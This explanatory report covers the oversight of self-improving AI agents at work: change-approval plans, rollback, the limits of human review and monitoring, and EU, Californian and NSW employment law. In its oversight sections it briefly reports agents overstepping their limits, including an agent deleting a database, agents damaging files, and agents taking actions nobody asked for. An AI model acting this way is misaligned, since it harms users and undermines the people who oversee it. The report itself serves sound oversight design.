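Managers will want to look at the results every week. If they run the usual significance test each week for seven weeks and act on the first alarm, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 17 per cent. That may be acceptable when acting means returning to the old version, since this does little harm. Widening a release after one good week is riskier, so the company could let managers reverse a change early but require the full trial before they expand it.

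### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has a detailed model for approving changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before significantly changing a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application.

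FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the edition that the FDA issued in August 2025 keeps:

- A description lists a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen and whether software will apply them automatically.
- A protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
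- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, to guard against small losses building up. If a version fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.

The guidance gives the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer can put a retrained model into use if it raises fewer false alarms and its ability to detect real instability stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs to submit a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing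 predictions.

Changes to the plan itself generally need a new application too. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may face legal action.

The invoice company could write a similar plan. The plan might let the loop reword the freight instructions without further approval as long as accuracy stayed within a set margin for every group of suppliers, but require a new decision before the agent could pay a new kind of charge. This approach suits changes that someone can describe in advance, but a language model that writes its own instructions will often propose changes the plan doesn't list. The plan also loses much of its value if the team that runs the agent approves it, because the FDA's approach depends on an outside reviewer.

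### What companies do now

Companies seem divided over whether automatic tests are enough to approve a change. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 75 per cent in July and 56 per cent in August said their organisation either allowed some changes to live systems on automatic test results alone or was working towards it. In August only 32 per cent said their organisation already allowed this, for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20 per cent in July to 42 per cent in August.

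The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would give the 56 per cent figure a margin of error of about 9 points, and these respondents were self-selected readers and panel members, with a different group each month. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88 to 61 per cent. It is reasonable to conclude from the surveys that opinion is unsettled, but they are weak evidence that a fifth of companies changed their minds in a month.

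VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (July 2026) put the share at two thirds of 157 enterprises, possibly because it also counted those without autonomous agents. The academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found a more cautious approach, with 74 per cent of the agents studied depending mainly on human evaluation.

Respondents had reason for doubt, as 61 per cent of those whose organisations test before release said in August that, within the past year, an AI agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

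Vendors are nevertheless selling more automation. *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a product that keeps adjusting agents after a business has deployed them. Kore.ai says the customer sets goals for areas such as task completion, business rules and cost, and Autoloop scores each proposed change against all of them, so that a cost saving can't make an agent less safe without being noticed. It says Autoloop then rewrites only the part of the agent responsible for a failure. Riley's report includes no independent test of these claims. Kore.ai also says that 79 per cent of enterprises in its own survey had reversed an action taken by an AI agent, but this doesn't show how often companies restore an earlier version of an agent.

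### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old instructions is usually the easy part of a rollback. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out that the company must also restore search indexes, links to other components and any settings derived from the faulty version. Notes that the agent wrote under the faulty version need checking as well. Later changes complicate the rollback further. If version 31 introduced the fault and versions 32 to 35 built on it, returning to version 30 also discards four months of good repairs, and removing only the bad rule creates a combination that nobody has tested.

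A restored version may not behave as it used to. Akhtyamov notes that his log records changes but can't guarantee that the system will reproduce its earlier behaviour. The same instructions can produce different results if the provider has updated the model, the model's settings have changed, or a tool returns different data. A company can reduce this risk by fixing the model version where the provider allows it and regularly running a standard set of questions. It should test the restored version before giving it the full workload, because a rollback can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

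Restoring an earlier version of the system does not undo payments or emails already sent. The company first has to stop further payments, then review what the faulty version did. If the company records which version made each payment, it can rerun the old version on the same invoices with payments turned off, and give clerks the invoices where the results differ. This finds the payments that the change affected, but it misses mistakes that both versions make.

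The company can't always reverse a change's effects outside its own systems. A supplier that received a wrong payment may have spent it, and its billing software may have learned that the agent accepts extra charges. If the agent emailed a confidential price to a competitor, the company can ask the competitor to delete the email, but the competitor has already read it. The approver therefore needs to know which effects the company could reverse. A change that can cause irreversible effects should have a longer trial or a holding period before its actions take effect.

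## Can people at work supervise a system that acts faster than they can check?

Checking everything the invoice agent does would use up much of the labour it saves. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 20,000 invoices, the checks take 667 hours a month, which is full-time work for four or five people. Even then, the clerk has only ten seconds for each of the agent's 12 steps. That may be enough time to compare an amount with an order, but not to read a supplier's explanation of a freight charge.

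Many companies keep their agents' runs short enough for a person to follow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that 68 per cent of the 86 deployed systems in *Measuring Agents in Production* ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The invoice agent takes about 12,000 steps every working day.

### Choosing what to check

The company could check only the risky invoices, such as those over £10,000, those from new suppliers and those with changed bank details. If these make up 5 per cent of the total, checking them takes 33 hours a month. But the clerks will find only the kinds of error that somebody expected. If the agent wrongly pays £40 for freight on an ordinary invoice from a familiar supplier, nobody will check that invoice.

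The agent could also flag the invoices it is unsure about. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. On 20,000 invoices, that difference would be 1,920 checks, or 64 hours a month. A buyer who compares only the accuracy of two agents could badly misjudge how much checking each one needs.

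In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25 per cent of software developers had used AI to decide which code changes deserved a closer look. This works badly if the selecting model tends to miss the same problems as the agent, so the company should write at least some of the conditions for a closer look as fixed rules.

A random sample can reveal errors that nobody expected. If a share p of invoices is wrong and a clerk examines n of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

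1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of invoices are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error and takes about ten hours to check. Even if the sample contains no errors, the agent could still be getting just under 1 per cent of invoices wrong, or nearly 200 a month.

Sampling works poorly for rare, costly errors. Suppose that five of the month's 20,000 invoices are fraudulent:

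| What the clerks check | Invoices | Hours a month | Chance that the check includes a fraudulent invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 667 | 100% |
| The riskiest 5% | 1,000 | 33 | Depends on whether the rules flag fraud |
| A random sample | 299 | 10 | 7% |

The clerks would need to spend 300 hours checking about 9,000 invoices to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. Checking the risky invoices and a random sample of the rest makes more sense. Errors in the sample also show what the risk rules are missing.

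### Attention when little goes wrong

These calculations assume that a clerk who looks at a wrong invoice will notice the error. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why engineers in process plants and aviation had reason to doubt this. Designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machine. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

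She also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies. A clerk who opens invoices one at a time has an easier task than someone watching a dial, but errors are rare for the clerk too. If 1 per cent of invoices are wrong and each invoice takes two minutes to check, the clerk will see an error about once every three hours and 20 minutes.

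People may also give too much weight to a computer's answer even when they are paying attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this "automation bias" as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the other nine paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake. An experienced accounts clerk may therefore do better than the average participant.

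In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice errors that trigger no warning. They gave 36 people six Python programming tasks and a coding agent to carry them out. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

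The time people spent was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed it 57 per cent of the time and beginners 17 per cent, but the groups had only seven and six people. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

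If the invoice company's clerks recognised only 39 per cent of errors, they would need to check about 760 random invoices instead of 299 for the same 95 per cent chance of finding an error. Invoices aren't programs, so the company would have to measure what share of errors its own clerks recognise.

A better display may save time without making people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The person and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts, even though the person had a full record of the agent's steps.

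The researchers then built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which may have been chance. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. When people using the display missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. That is a reason to test a new display on known errors rather than ask clerks whether they like it.

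### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed data on supervision, but it also develops and sells the agent concerned, and its own model classified much of the data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it work without approving any actions about 20 per cent of the time. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. These users also interrupted more. New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

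The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

This may be true, but interruptions don't show how closely people were watching. According to Anthropic's own classification, 17 per cent of them occurred because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent work. They mostly set limits in advance, agreed a plan with the agent and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

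These developers gave their agents small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch them work. They also took shortcuts when reviewing the results. Some assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that the agent had done what its plan said. These shortcuts become riskier as tasks get longer.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. Most of the permission requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A company therefore shouldn't treat a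 high approval rate as evidence that it should give an agent more freedom.

That month Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a separate model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default.

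Software companies have also had to change how they review finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company where the number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The company kept up by having AI review some changes and approving others automatically, rather than by getting people to review faster.

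Its rough measures of quality did not worsen. The share of changes that went into use stayed about the same, and the number that developers later reversed grew more slowly than the total number of changes. This is evidence that less human review does not always mean worse work, although developers can reverse only the errors they find.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI authorship. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes written with AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI's work. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of changes from contributors the study calls "fleet operators". That group's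 rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so agents can't explain all of its low rate.

### Approving each action, or setting limits and stopping the system

Some people want a person to approve each consequential action. They can point to cases like PocketOS, where an agent deleted a database in nine seconds. A supervisor with a stop button would have been too late, but a request for approval would have given someone a chance to refuse. Others think that people who get such requests all day will approve them without reading them, and that narrow permissions, alerts and the authority to stop the system give better protection.

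Anthropic's largest experiment supports the second view. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue seems to make people less likely to catch a dangerous command, but most testers approved it even early in a session.

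Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting an employer's database. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests lead to careless approval, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about protection against hidden instructions.

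Approval worked better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a simulation in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 60 per cent of the seven, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw only the actions that a model referred to them.

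A third group wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things, and blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules worked reliably only when people chose "never", which blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions it applied to.

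The study had a single author, involved no real money and had no formal ethics review. Its results also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because buying a lounge pass is far less harmful than running a dangerous command. Still, Yan's participants had better conditions for careful approval than Anthropic's testers did. They saw at most 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went too far, while Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many requests.

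*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also shows the importance of clear approval requests. It analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear; some involved both problems. People are more likely to report an agent that damages files than one that doesn't, so these figures don't measure how common such damage is.

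The conditions for each approach to work are different:

| Approach | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of consequential actions | Few requests, each with a plain description of its effect and enough time to check it | People stop reading |
| Narrow permissions | Someone outside the improvement loop who sets and reviews them | The agent can still do harm within its permissions |
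| Alerts | Few false alarms, and somebody on duty to respond | People learn to dismiss them |
| Authority to stop the system | A stop that works at once, and no penalty for a mistaken one | Harm may occur before anyone reacts |

If a clerk at the invoice company had to approve every payment, they would receive 1,000 requests each working day, or one every 29 seconds. If the company required approval only for payments over £10,000 and changes of bank details, there might be 200 requests a month. A clerk could spend ten minutes on each, which would take 33 hours in total, the same as the two-minute risk checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that each request show how easily the action can be undone and let the person modify the action as well as accept or reject it, and that the agent stay paused if nobody answers.

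Alerts can create the same overload as requests for approval. Suppose 200 of 20,000 invoices a month are wrong, and an alert system catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. The clerks would get 180 useful alerts and 990 false alarms. With about 85 per cent of alerts false, they would probably start to dismiss them quickly.

A stop button works only if harm builds up slowly enough for someone to use it. The invoice agent pays about two invoices a minute, so if the manager takes half an hour to decide whether to stop it, about 60 more payments go out, unless the company holds each payment for a few days before releasing it. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap. That isn't possible for an aircraft in flight, but most invoices can wait a day, so the company can set its agent to stop itself at the first sign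 of trouble.

The two camps differ less than they seem to. Anthropic argues that effective supervision means being able to intervene when it matters, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Much of the disagreement is about how many actions are consequential. Anthropic estimated from its February data that only 0.8 per cent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. Payment is one of the invoice agent's 12 steps, or about 8 per cent of its actions, so a review rule that suits the average agent could overwhelm the clerks here.

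### The supervisor's job

A clerk who must approve 1,000 payments a day cannot check them properly. The company has to base the number of checks on how long a careful one takes, not on how many invoices arrive. It also has to show the clerk the order and the supplier's reply along with the agent's conclusion, and let the clerk refuse a payment without proving that it is wrong. If a manager praises clerks for clearing the queue and questions every refusal, they have no real authority to refuse, even if company rules allow it.

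This also affects who should take the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of responsibility under which a company must be able to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. A clerk who had 29 seconds to approve a false delivery note meets neither condition, and the signature shows only that the clerk clicked. The manager who set the quota, or whoever approved the agent's rule, had more influence. Records of how long each check took and what the clerk could see would help a company decide such cases fairly.

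Systems that learn are harder to supervise. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study relied on knowing what their agent usually got wrong, but an agent that revises its instructions every month can make that knowledge outdated. The supervisor needs to hear about each change before it takes effect, even if someone else approves it. Careless approvals can also do lasting harm if the improvement loop uses them as evidence that the agent was right.

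Software developers already report a heavier workload. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent said they had had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. People interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found the agent's code harder to understand because they hadn't written it. When they asked it for a correction, they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

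There is less evidence on job quality, and it is older. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst kinds of job because it is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives people no chance to gain or keep the skills that responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also cited a preliminary 1979 study in which operators reported less stress and better health when they had clear information and the process was easy to control. The study found only correlations, and its control rooms were very different from an accounts department.

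Bainbridge also expected skills to fade. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Some AI users already notice their skills fading. One of 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty". That is only one person's impression, and a clerk who no longer types in invoices may not miss the skill. It would matter more if nobody at the company could still work out from an order's terms who has to pay for freight.

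Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. The invoice company could similarly have clerks work out the right payment for the 299 sampled invoices before they see the agent's answer. At three minutes each, this would take 15 hours a month instead of ten. The clerks would keep their skills, and the agent's answer couldn't influence theirs.

The company could also mix a few invoices with known errors into the sample to measure how many the clerks catch. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting it. The company should therefore tell the clerks that the sample includes test cases, and use the results to set their workload, not to punish clerks who miss a test case.

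## What does the law require of employers that use these systems?

Most AI-specific duties depend on what an employer uses a system for rather than how it works. An employer whose agent only pays suppliers has few of these duties. If the invoice company also has the agent score clerks on how many planted errors they catch, and the scores affect their pay, many more duties apply because the agent is evaluating people at work.

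Ordinary law covers the invoice agent in any case. The company owes its suppliers what their contracts specify, whether a clerk or a program makes the payment. Paying a fraudster doesn't normally cancel the debt to the real supplier.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on AI at work. It covers organisations based in the EU, and those elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The examples here assume the invoice company has clerks in an EU country.

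### High-risk uses at work

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The employment entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended for recruiting people, deciding on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
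|---|---|
| Checks and pays invoices | No |
| Sends each query to whichever clerk is free | Probably not, since the choice doesn't depend on how a clerk behaves |
| Sends difficult queries to the clerks with the best records | Yes |
| Scores clerks on planted errors so that managers can evaluate them | Yes |
| Filters applications for a job in accounts | Yes |
| Infers clerks' moods from their faces or voices | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

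A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasons. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated analysis of someone's performance at work, so it wouldn't apply to the clerks' scores.

Two lighter duties can also apply to the invoice agent. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. This matters when the agent emails a supplier's staff. The employer must also support "AI literacy" among the staff who work with the agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, weakened this duty, so employers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

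A self-optimising agent could move into the high-risk category without anyone planning it. Suppose the improvement loop finds that invoices clear sooner when they go to the clerks who approve fastest, and drafts a rule to send those clerks more work. The company's payment system would then be allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends, so a lawyer could argue that a rule nobody intended does not change the system's category. That argument would be much weaker if a manager had approved the rule, or had known about it and left it in place.

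### When the EU duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment didn't postpone the ban on reading workers' emotions, which has applied since February 2025.

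The Act also makes a concession for older systems. A high-risk system that is lawfully in use before the new requirements start to apply to it can stay in use without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An agent that edits its instructions every month could lose this concession, but the Act doesn't specify how large a change has to be, or whether 12 small edits can add up to a significant one.

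### What the provider and the employer must do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that buys an agent is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental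 rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

Neither article sets a minimum time for a check. A clerk with 29 seconds for each approval would have a good argument that the company hadn't provided the necessary support, but a regulator or court would have to decide. The experiments on human review suggest that a company could formally meet these requirements and still miss most errors.

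Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It must also inform people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The article doesn't expressly require a new notice each time the system revises itself. The Act allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better. In Germany, for example, a works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

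For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) of the Act requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operations.

In an invented example, clerks A and B both take two minutes to answer an easy query and six to answer a difficult one. The agent happens to give A a mix with 60 per cent difficult queries and B a mix with 20 per cent. A's average is then 4.4 minutes and B's is 2.8, so A appears to take 57 per cent longer. If the agent uses these averages to score the clerks and allocate next month's work, its own earlier choices have biased its data. It could avoid this by comparing clerks only on queries of similar difficulty, or by allocating some queries at random.

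### When does a revised system need a new assessment?

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of employment systems do this themselves, without an outside body. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change made after release counts as substantial if:

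- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The US similarly allows changes to medical software to be approved in advance under a plan, but a regulator reviews that plan, while the provider of an employment system in the EU assesses its own.

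Suppose the invoice company uses an agent to share out queries among clerks, and its documentation allows the agent to adjust how much weight it gives to speed and accuracy, within fixed limits.

| Change the agent makes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It learns that "carriage" means freight | Not substantial, because compliance and purpose are unaffected |
| It gives accuracy more weight, within the limits | Not substantial, because the provider determined the change in advance |
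| It begins to use clerks' sick leave to predict their speed | Probably substantial, because it was unplanned and could discriminate against disabled staff |
| It begins to recommend clerks for dismissal | Substantial, because the system has a new purpose |

The harder case is a provider that writes only "the agent may revise its own instructions", which describes how changes happen but not what they will be. The better reading is that this isn't enough, since Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system and its performance that the provider has determined, and nobody can assess a change without knowing its limits. A provider can't list every sentence a language model might write, but it could set limits, such as the data the agent may use, the decisions it may influence and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group of workers, and treat any edit that exceeds them as creating a new system.

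The Act also leaves unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its model stays frozen and only its instructions change. The Act regulates the whole system, and its definition of AI mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which suggests that edits to the harness count as learning. If they don't, the provider can't rely on Article 43(4), although changes it planned would still fall outside the general definition of substantial modification. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but these can't bind the courts.

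### Decisions without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already restricts some uses that the AI Act won't cover until December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as dismissal does.

Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the employee can still give their own view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

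A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of clerks may be an automated decision if a manager always dismisses the clerk ranked last.

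In 2025 the Court of Justice held that people can obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This explanation is harder to give when an agent revises its instructions, because a description of the version used in November may not explain a decision made in March. The company needs to know which version produced each score and be able to describe it.

Payments to companies mostly fall outside these rules because the GDPR protects people. But some suppliers are individuals, such as self-employed electricians, and the agent's refusal to pay a large bill could affect them significantly.

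The rules may also change. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, and Britain has already replaced its version with one that permits more automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets stricter rules for digital labour platforms, such as delivery and taxi apps, that use automated systems to organise people's work. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can get written reasons for such decisions and ask for a review, and the platform must answer the request within two weeks. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override them and be protected from dismissal for doing so.

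Platforms must also inform workers before making changes to these systems that affect working conditions. This suits self-optimising software better than the AI Act's single notice. If an agent made weekly changes to how it allocated deliveries, the platform would have to tell couriers about each change that affected their working conditions before it took effect. The directive doesn't cover an ordinary accounts department.

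Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, as Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. Several were running late that autumn:

- Germany had published no draft law by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Three days earlier the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government for a bill.
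- The Czech Republic had a draft, but expected its main provisions to start on 1 January 2027. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow.
- Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*.

A directive binds governments, so a courier generally can't enforce it against a private platform until national law creates the duty. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A platform that operates in several countries therefore has to check the law in each one.

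### California, New South Wales and Singapore

California's law concentrates on discipline and dismissal. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the person can't corroborate or concludes is misleading.

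Suppose the invoice agent reports that a clerk caught only 3 of 20 planted errors. The reviewer could open the 20 invoices and find that the clerk's screen didn't show the relevant order terms for 12 of them. The score would then be accurate but misleading, and the company couldn't use it to dismiss the clerk.

If the decision goes ahead, the employer must give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data. The law doesn't define "primarily", which will probably cause disputes. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer whose agent has since rewritten its scoring method without keeping the old version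 would struggle to prove either.

The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek other remedies in court. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers against management by algorithm. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called the bill the first of its kind in the US. An earlier version also covered hiring and promotion, but HR Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements". Ordinary discrimination law still applies to hiring.

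New South Wales regulates these systems under workplace safety law. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. This definition covers the invoice agent, even though the agent makes no decisions about anyone's employment. A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such systems don't put workers' health and safety at risk.

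A business that uses a system to allocate work has a separate duty to consider excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance and discrimination, according to Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026). An agent that sends one clerk 1,000 payments a day to approve could breach this duty even if every payment is correct. The EU's AI Act would probably not treat that agent as high-risk.

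Union officials with a permit will be able to require help inspecting a system if they suspect a breach, after giving at least 48 hours' notice. A self-optimising agent could change the relevant rule in that time, so an inspector would need the version record as well as the current instructions.

The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but its main duties had not started by June. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, they begin on a date that the government sets, at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on inspections. But the law firm Holding Redlich thinks the safety duties needn't wait for the guidelines. Employers still have responsibilities in the meantime, because SafeWork NSW regards the general duty as a clarification of one that already exists.

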